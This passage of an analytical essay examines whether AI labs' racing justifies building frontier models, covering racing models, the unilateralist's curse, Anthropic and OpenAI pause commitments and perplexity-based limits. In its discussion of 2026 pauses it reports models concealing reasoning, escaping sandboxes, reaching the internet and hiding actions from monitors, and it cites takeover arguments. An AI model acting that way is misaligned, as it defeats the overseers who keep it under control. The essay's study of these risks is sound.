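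Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for a related reason. He writes that studying the alignment of models at that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Anthropic's Sam Bowman writes in his essay *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology".

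Safety researchers need access to good models, but that does not require any lab to be ahead of its competitors. METR's investigators learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents in six days at the company's offices, without building anything. Some of the most useful techniques also began with systems far from the frontier. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used Atari games and simulated robots to develop training from human feedback, which later made chatbots usable. If researchers really can learn so much from current models, that is also a reason to spend longer studying them before building the next one, as Amodei now proposes.

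A leading company has influence that a research group lacks. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition spread them. He says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

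We don't know how many of these things would have happened anyway. Advocacy groups that have never trained a model also worked for the California law. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that only parts of its theory of change have worked. It had hoped that by the time models became highly capable, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would coordinate on safeguards too difficult for one company alone.

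A company's influence can also lead others to weaken their safeguards. When Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", though it acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave commitments in place that a company won't follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

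### Whether a careful lab speeds up the race

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME that holding back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". The episode is good evidence that one small lab's restraint does little to delay a race.

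A new product can also make competitors hurry. Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, according to the New York Times, and Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. The same thing happened when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Altman welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei called it a milestone that a Chinese company might be joining the handful of companies able to train frontier models.

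Anthropic has probably sped up the field too. By March 2024, its Claude 3 was by some measures the best publicly available model. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but considers the company's record good enough to justify this. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that if the company with the best model wants to slow AI self-improvement, it should stop its own staff from using that model for AI research. Howard himself wants everyone to have access to that process rather than to slow it down.

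A careful lab may also make AI development look respectable. In a debate described in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira said that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence.

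Some invented numbers show how the gains and losses compare. Suppose that without the careful lab, whoever builds the decisive system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The careful lab would have a 10% chance, and if it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of being first. The overall risk falls to 17.5%:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

If the extra competition makes everyone cut corners and raises each lab's risk by a fifth, to 12% and 24%, the total is 21%, slightly worse than if the careful lab had never existed. The break-even point is a rise of about 14%. But if the lab's example also persuades its rivals to cut their risk from 20% to 15% before the effect of competition, the total is 16.5%, and the lab has reduced the overall risk. In this example, the lab's influence on others matters more than its own caution, because it will probably not be first. That is a reason to take Amodei's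 Race to the Top seriously and to ask for better evidence that it works.

### A model of racing

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how competition can reduce safety. In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds AI first, and it avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

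Suppose two teams, Red with a capability of 0.8 and Blue with 0.5, know each other's capability and have an enmity of 1. If Red chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be zero, and Blue could win with any safety level below 0.5. Blue would do so because it prefers an almost even chance of success to letting Red win. Red therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, so that Blue couldn't overtake it even by abandoning safety altogether. Red then wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

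In general the leader can afford a safety level of

s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, Red can raise its safety to 0.6. Blue could still overtake by choosing a level just below 0.3, but the gamble would be worth no more to it than letting Red win, which it now values at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

More teams usually increase the risk, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. Knowing the rivals' strength can also increase it. Suppose each team has a random capability between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead, which averages 1/(n + 1).

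| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows the capabilities | Average chance if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The difference is larger for two teams with an enmity of 0.5, which take no risk if they know nothing but run an average risk of about 42% if they know everything. Two teams that know they are level will drop almost all their precautions, but a team has less reason to take risks when it can't tell whether the race is close.

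Unlike the teams in the model, real labs can negotiate, and governments can regulate them. The model also leaves out what labs can learn about each other's safety measures, which embedded evaluators are supposed to check. That information might calm a race, because a lab could confirm that a rival had slowed down. Every team in the model has the same attitude to risk, so it can't represent a lab that is more cautious than its rivals. It does support Amodei's claim that a leader can only slow down by as much as its lead allows, but in the model reducing hostility works just as well as widening the lead.

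A later model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute supports the emphasis on attitudes. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes one of the model's scenarios, in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't end it. The column criticizes Amodei's September essay for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

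### The unilateralist's curse

Labs can end up building something most of them think is dangerous, even if none of them wants to race. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, illustrates this problem with a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

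Suppose that five labs each examine a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Although each lab is right nine times out of ten, the group still fails two times in five. If the labs agreed to go ahead only when at least three of them thought the system was safe, the chance of a mistake would be less than 1%.

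The labs' mistakes would not be independent, because they use similar tests and hire one another's staff. If they all made the same errors, the chance that somebody would go ahead would be 10%, but a vote wouldn't reduce it. The true chance is probably between 10% and 41%.

The same arithmetic applies to a lab that has correctly judged the system dangerous but is tempted to build it because it expects someone else to. If each of the four other labs has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The lab's restraint would therefore prevent the system from being built about two times out of three. If the lab builds it on the assumption that a rival certainly will, it raises the chance that the system gets built from 34% to 100%.

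Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people who could each act alone give weight to the group's judgement. If only one lab thinks a system is safe, it should ask why the others disagree before concluding that they are too cautious. Bostrom and his co-authors also note that if any one lab could veto a project, the most pessimistic lab would decide, and good projects would fail too often.

### Whether it excuses anything

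Critics of the labs argue that if it is wrong to endanger people without a justification, it is still wrong when others are willing to do it. They compare the labs to a getaway driver, whom most people would not excuse just because the gang had another driver waiting.

Bernard Williams gave a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do the work faster. Williams objected to judging actions only by their results, because on that view George should accept, and his horror at doing such work is just one more factor to weigh.

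A consequentialist would reply that George isn't the only person who matters. If his presence really would delay the weapons, then by refusing he puts his own clear conscience ahead of the people they would kill. Someone whose hospital is at risk from a rogue AI agent would surely prefer a lower risk to a higher one, whichever company was responsible. The consequentialist is right about this, so a careful lab can't be condemned simply for building such systems.

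But George's excuse depends on his slowing the work. If he has to work as fast as his rival would to keep the job, he loses that excuse, and the weapons programme has gained a capable chemist, even if he feels guilty about it. A lab that keeps pace with its competitors risks ending up in the same position.

The labs also have more influence than George over the situation they complain about. Each correctly expects the others to continue, but the others would continue partly because they expect the same of it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each stop if their rivals did, then each bears some blame for continuing until it has seriously tried to reach an agreement. Antitrust law makes some agreements difficult, as Amodei points out, and the labs cannot sign treaties with China themselves, but they can say publicly what terms they would accept.

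### What would show that a lab is wrong

The argument, as labs usually state it, is hard to test because it depends on what would happen if the lab didn't exist. A lab that makes the argument sincerely could still say in advance what evidence would change its mind.

An agreement to stop at some limit would be the clearest test of a lab's claim that it is building only because its rivals are. If every other lab close to the frontier accepted a limit that outsiders could verify, that lab should accept it too. If it found new reasons to continue, competition was not its real reason. The argument is also weaker when a lab has a long lead. A lab that is six months ahead with a dangerous capability can't say that someone else would have built it this month, so it should be willing to spend most of that lead on safety.

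A company that claims to be more careful than its likely replacements needs to be compared with them. The UK institute has already put models from different companies through the same test. Regular tests of that kind, along with incident counts from evaluators given the same access at every lab, would show whether the company was safer than its rivals. If it proved only average over several years, its argument would rest mainly on its research and its influence. It could support those by listing safety results that it could not have obtained with last year's model, and practices that competitors adopted because of it.

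Evidence about acceleration would be the hardest to get, since it is mostly in other companies' private records. Those companies know whether they released a system earlier or shortened testing because of what a rival was about to do. An investigator who could see those decisions might find that a supposedly careful lab had caused most of the haste.

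## Promises to stop, pauses and limited release

A lab can slow down even if it expects its rivals to carry on. It can promise to stop under stated conditions, pause, sell a model only to selected customers or keep it for its own staff. Labs can also agree on shared limits, and a government can ban some kinds of AI. These options reduce risk at different stages.

| Option | Where it reduces risk | What can still go wrong |
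|---|---|---|
| Conditional promise to pause | Whichever stages the promise names | The company decides whether the conditions apply, and can rewrite them |
| Temporary pause | Usually training and testing | Models already in use carry on, and the risk returns when work resumes |
| Limited release | Misuse by customers | Accidents in training and internal use, or misuse by approved customers |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers, and accidents in their work | Accidents in training, testing and the lab's own work |
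| Agreed limit on capability | Training of models beyond the limit, and everything that follows | Accidents with models below the limit, or undetected cheating |
| Legal ban | Every stage, for the systems it covers | Secret development, or development in countries without the ban |

Keeping a model internal provides only limited protection. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling to control unreleased models, some of which concealed their reasoning. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

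### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required protections. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for its protections, so the promise covered training as well as release.

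In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he ordered more tests, a decision he called painful. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The episode is some evidence that the company took its policy seriously under commercial pressure, although the delay was short and the test results supported the release it wanted.

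The following month, Anthropic was still promising to put protections in place before releasing any model able to help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

But Anthropic had already changed another part of the policy. In 2023 it had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what to look for next. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, without having published the detailed warning tests it had promised for ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* questions what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that its current policy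 did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. "Quietly" is a fair description because the main list of revisions didn't mention the change, but Anthropic did disclose it in a marked-up PDF linked from its website.

In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic also said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In Version 3.0, released in February 2026, it dropped the general promise to pause and made a narrower one for when it has a significant lead. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history*, a fictional account of such a pause, quotes the new wording, under which Anthropic would "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it had a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or no longer had that lead.

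The old promise depended mainly on whether Anthropic's protections were good enough for its own model. The new one also depends on how far behind Anthropic's rivals are, which the company can only estimate. If the American labs are usually a few months apart, a pause under this promise would last a few months at most, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against stopping for years, but the original promise mattered most when stopping was expensive and rivals were close.

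OpenAI's promises also depend on its rivals. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a condition OpenAI said was meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

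These conditions don't allow a company to simply copy a reckless competitor. But once a dangerous system is available, a company can argue that another adds little risk, so the condition on overall harm may be easy to meet. If several labs adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful lab.

The framework is stricter about "Critical" capabilities. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, it paused some of the work. It released the model the next month after judging its own safeguards sufficient. The rule may well have made OpenAI more careful, but OpenAI itself decided when it had complied.

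### What the companies held back

The pauses and delays of 2026 were real, but they were all narrower than "stopping AI".

| What the company held back | Length | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | No general release planned for this version | Use by Anthropic and more than 40 selected organisations |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for deployment, August | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until August 28 | Other research and existing products |
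| Training, evaluation and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, September | 11 days, ending October 1 | Security testing with agents, and existing products |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended from September 28 | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Work on existing models |
| Use of new Anthropic models to improve their successors | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Other uses of the new model, and research with older ones |

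Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Eleven companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined Project Glasswing, a programme to use the model for defensive work. The aim was to fix important software before attackers had similar tools, which Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other developers to release within six to 18 months. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million to open-source security organisations.

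The offer was generous, but credits cost the company less than their face value and can win it customers. Graham said Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so we can't count all the forgone sales as a sacrifice. The restriction gave defenders a head start but could not prevent accidents inside Anthropic, which had already been using the model.

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the hold on its largest planned frontier run ended on August 28, six days before Astra's release. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially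 exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The pause was clearly worthwhile because it gave OpenAI time to find and fix serious weaknesses. One was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, so the fix also helped people outside OpenAI. But the agents' success also makes OpenAI's earlier decision to keep training look worse, because the environment had weaknesses that OpenAI's own models could find.

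OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not explain the restart until October 23, so outsiders could not examine its reasons beforehand. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

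OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Withholding a nearly finished product costs more than delaying one far from release, because the company has already paid for most of the work. OpenAI later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but it gave no figure.

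### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted Anthropic's delay. The company used the time to move technical staff to safety and security, build computing systems that better protect its models from theft, and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though we can't tell from that total how many were serious. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic also postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model, which reduces a risk that delaying pre-training does not.

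The Associated Press reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay "substantial", given how close the American labs are to one another. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up about half its lead. But six weeks is about 12% of a year, and La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that in September he thought gaining a year or two for safety work could be especially valuable.

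Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays", though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Updating a model already on sale may be much safer than releasing a new one, but a large enough update can make the distinction meaningless. The public would need to know how much an update may improve a model before it counts as new.

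Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait is an attempt to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human help. Amodei has recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

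Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of its old model, or 60 days with the help of its new one. If the lab waits 14 days before using the new model, the old model completes 14/120 of the work. The rest takes about 53 days with the new model, for a total of about 67. The 14-day wait delays the next model by only about a week.

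| Wait | Time to build the next model | Delay caused by the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | None |
| 14 days | 67 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 45 days |

The wait matters more if self-improvement becomes very fast. If each model helps to build the next, Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's rule would therefore prevent the most extreme scenarios, where models improve themselves daily, but would barely affect the current pace. Amodei says he may lengthen the wait. Anthropic will also have to decide what counts as capability research, since some work, such as fixing a bug in the training software, could improve both safety and capability.

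### Limits that every lab would share

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their chains of thought. Pachocki expects AI to help with safety research, but thinks this help is unlikely to keep up if AI begins to speed up pre-training.

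He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

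The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's scores. The probabilities below are geometric averages calculated from those scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI found or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
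| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

Pachocki's best argument is that new abilities have appeared at particular scores without anyone predicting them. After OpenAI upgraded it, a model with a score of about 0.76 began answering long-standing questions in mathematics one after another. OpenAI may not be testing for the next ability to appear, and a limit on hacking skill only works if hacking is the danger. A limit on perplexity could stop a lab before it reached a danger it didn't know about.

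A common measure would be hard to agree on, however, because the important differences are so small. Suppose two equally good models predict the same text with a total loss of 1,000 (the sum of −ln p over all the tokens). If one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,100, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.91. That difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though these two models are equally good. Labs could avoid this problem by measuring the loss per character on a shared set of secret texts, but they would have to keep those texts out of everyone's training data.

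Pachocki acknowledges that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses progress made after pre-training. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. This gap is serious because a lab could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its agents much better at hacking. The limit would have to include other tests, as Pachocki proposes.

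Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said the labs' scores are not directly comparable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Until someone sets them, every lab can support the idea without slowing down.

Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on November 30. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. This is an important commitment for a company founded to build advanced AI, but it is conditional, and they gave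 no test for deciding when people would be losing control.

Altman and Brockman also don't give governments a specific role in their essay or say what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. In 2023 they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that decisions about the most powerful systems needed "strong public oversight" and that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI. In 2026 Altman still said that society must decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but he and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on the standards.

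In an essay published the same day, Amodei called for a law under which regulators or licensed testers could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, so the two plans could work together. Neither plan would stop development altogether. A law would have the advantage of also binding companies that never wanted an agreement.

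### Those who want a halt

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think the companies can fix the problems with their unreleased models, while others think they should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so we don't know how many employees hold each view.

The best-known case for a halt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

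1. Developers grow AI systems by training and cannot choose precisely what goals the systems end up with.
2. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would probably have reasons to take control of resources that people need.
3. It would be capable enough to succeed.
4. People would not get a second attempt, because the first failure would kill those who might have corrected it.

They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. The first premise is well supported. Critics reject the second and third more often, because those premises depend on how a system that doesn't exist would behave. Labs usually answer the fourth by saying they can learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes, as OpenAI did after July.

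Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method which works on weaker systems may fail on the first one able to defeat it. A researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* similarly says that models smarter than us "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". OpenAI's repairs don't refute this, because its agents were not capable enough to prevent them. But the repairs show that developers can get useful warnings before a catastrophe, which makes the case for an immediate and total halt less certain than its supporters suggest.

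Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would bar anyone from holding more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without monitoring. Chips are a sensible target because frontier training needs huge numbers of them and only a few factories can make them. As training methods improve, however, a dangerous system will need fewer chips. The treaty would then have to lower its limit or restrict research, and Yudkowsky and Soares would accept both. People who doubt the danger would find this an extraordinary restriction on science.

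The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the US government could require American companies to pace development today "with essentially no further preparation". Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. Pacing is less restrictive than a permanent ban, and the group's position contradicts the claim that governments need years to prepare before acting.

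Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison sentence for anyone who develops artificial superintelligence, and a Democratic congresswoman has also called for a ban. Such a law would need a definition that a developer could apply before training. If abilities appear as unpredictably as Pachocki describes, a company might not know it had built something illegal until it tested the finished model. A limit on chips or perplexity would give clearer notice, but would also ban some harmless systems.

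### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is that the United States must win the AI race. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, and the companies instead promised at the White House to police themselves. If a small lead decided which country dominated the next century, even a six-week delay could be a serious mistake. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. Even on Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months, the country could stay ahead despite delays as short as those of 2026.

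David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. He wrote that leading models performed about equally well and that competition between them would stop any one company from gaining too much power. He was right that no lab had pulled far ahead, but competition cannot contain an agent that breaks out of a test. METR has since found that AI is helping to speed up Anthropic's work, which also weakens his case against a take-off.

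Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the labs their chips, calls the fears a distraction and sees no need for new regulation. But he also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead keep the labs closed until someone showed that superintelligence could be safe. The evidence available in 2026 was not enough to show either that the models were unsafe or that superintelligence could be safe. Huang also said that developers would face enormous civil and criminal liability for any damage. That threat gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would do little to prevent a disaster that bankrupted the company responsible, since the victims could not collect.

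## What a conflict of interest is and what the labs stand to gain

Jensen Huang was running Nvidia, which sells the labs their chips, when he called fears about AI a distraction. In November 2026 Nvidia also bought shares in Anthropic. These financial interests are a reason to check his argument before relying on it, though they don't make him wrong. The same is true when a lab tells the public that its own model is safe enough to train or sell.

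### A risk to judgement

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest could unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine published this definition in 2009, building on 1993 work by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, and it has become a standard one. The primary interest is whatever the person's role obliges them to serve, such as a patient's health or the integrity of research. The secondary interest may be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Wanting these things is usually not wrong. Rules concentrate on money mostly because it is easier to measure than ambition.

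When a lab decides whether to train or release a model, the primary interest is to judge the danger to other people accurately. The lab's secondary interests include revenue, its share price and the prestige of having the best model.

The legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects to redefining the term, arguing in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that it already had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy. Lawyers traditionally apply it to people who owe someone else their loyalty, such as trustees. Nobody accuses a carmaker of a conflict of interest for praising its own cars, because buyers know that it is trying to sell them. The labs' safety claims are more than advertising, because the labs also decide, on everyone's behalf, whether a model is too dangerous to build, and they ask the public to trust that decision. OpenAI and Anthropic also both describe their purpose as benefiting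 humanity. The term therefore fits them in something close to its traditional sense.

A doctor who prescribes a company's drug has a conflict of interest from the day she buys shares in that company, even if she prescribes the best drug every time. This is different from dishonesty, bias and error. She is dishonest if she believes another drug would be better and tells the patient otherwise. She is biased if the shares sway her judgement, whether or not she notices. She is in error if the drug is wrong for the patient, which could also happen to a doctor with no shares.

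Outsiders can't see the motives of people with a conflict of interest, and by the time anyone can judge their decisions, the damage may have happened. People with a conflict often say they would never let money affect their decisions. They may be right, but they may also be sincerely mistaken. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, unintentional bias can be more serious than deliberate misconduct, because biased people don't know that their behaviour has changed.

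Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic joined because she fears AI, and she owns 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million at the November offer price of $83 a share. She finds an odd result in a test of a new model. It could be a fault in the test or a sign that the model is deceiving people. If she reports it as serious, the company will delay the release. If the delay took 5% off the share price, she would lose about $207,500. She correctly concludes that the test was faulty.

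The researcher was honest, unbiased and correct, but she still had a conflict of interest. She had a lot to lose from the other answer, and nobody else could tell whether that had affected her. The National Academies committee judges how severe a conflict is partly by the size of the secondary interest, how much discretion the person has, how much harm a bad decision could do, and whether anyone holds the person to account. Her conflict would be milder if a colleague without shares checked the result, or if she had written down in advance which results would justify a delay. It would be worse if she could close the inquiry alone.

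She has a strong reason to get the answer right, because she thinks a bad enough mistake could kill her too. This reduces the danger of bias, but only for the largest risks, because a smaller failure, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers, doesn't threaten her.

Her belief in the company may be harder to guard against than her shares. If she thinks Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to make AI safer, a delay will seem to harm safety as well as sales. She may then feel she is choosing between two duties, even though one of them coincides with the company's commercial interest.

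Excluding everyone with a stake would often be a mistake. The National Academies committee gives the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery. A hospital might let that scientist help with an early trial, under safeguards, because nobody else knows how to administer the treatment safely. Labs have a similar problem because the people who understand a model best usually own shares in the company that made it.

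### Sponsors and evidence in other industries

The largest body of evidence on what happens when a company pays for studies of its own products comes from drug research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and four co-authors, pooled 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would find that the product worked and about 80 would reach a favourable conclusion.

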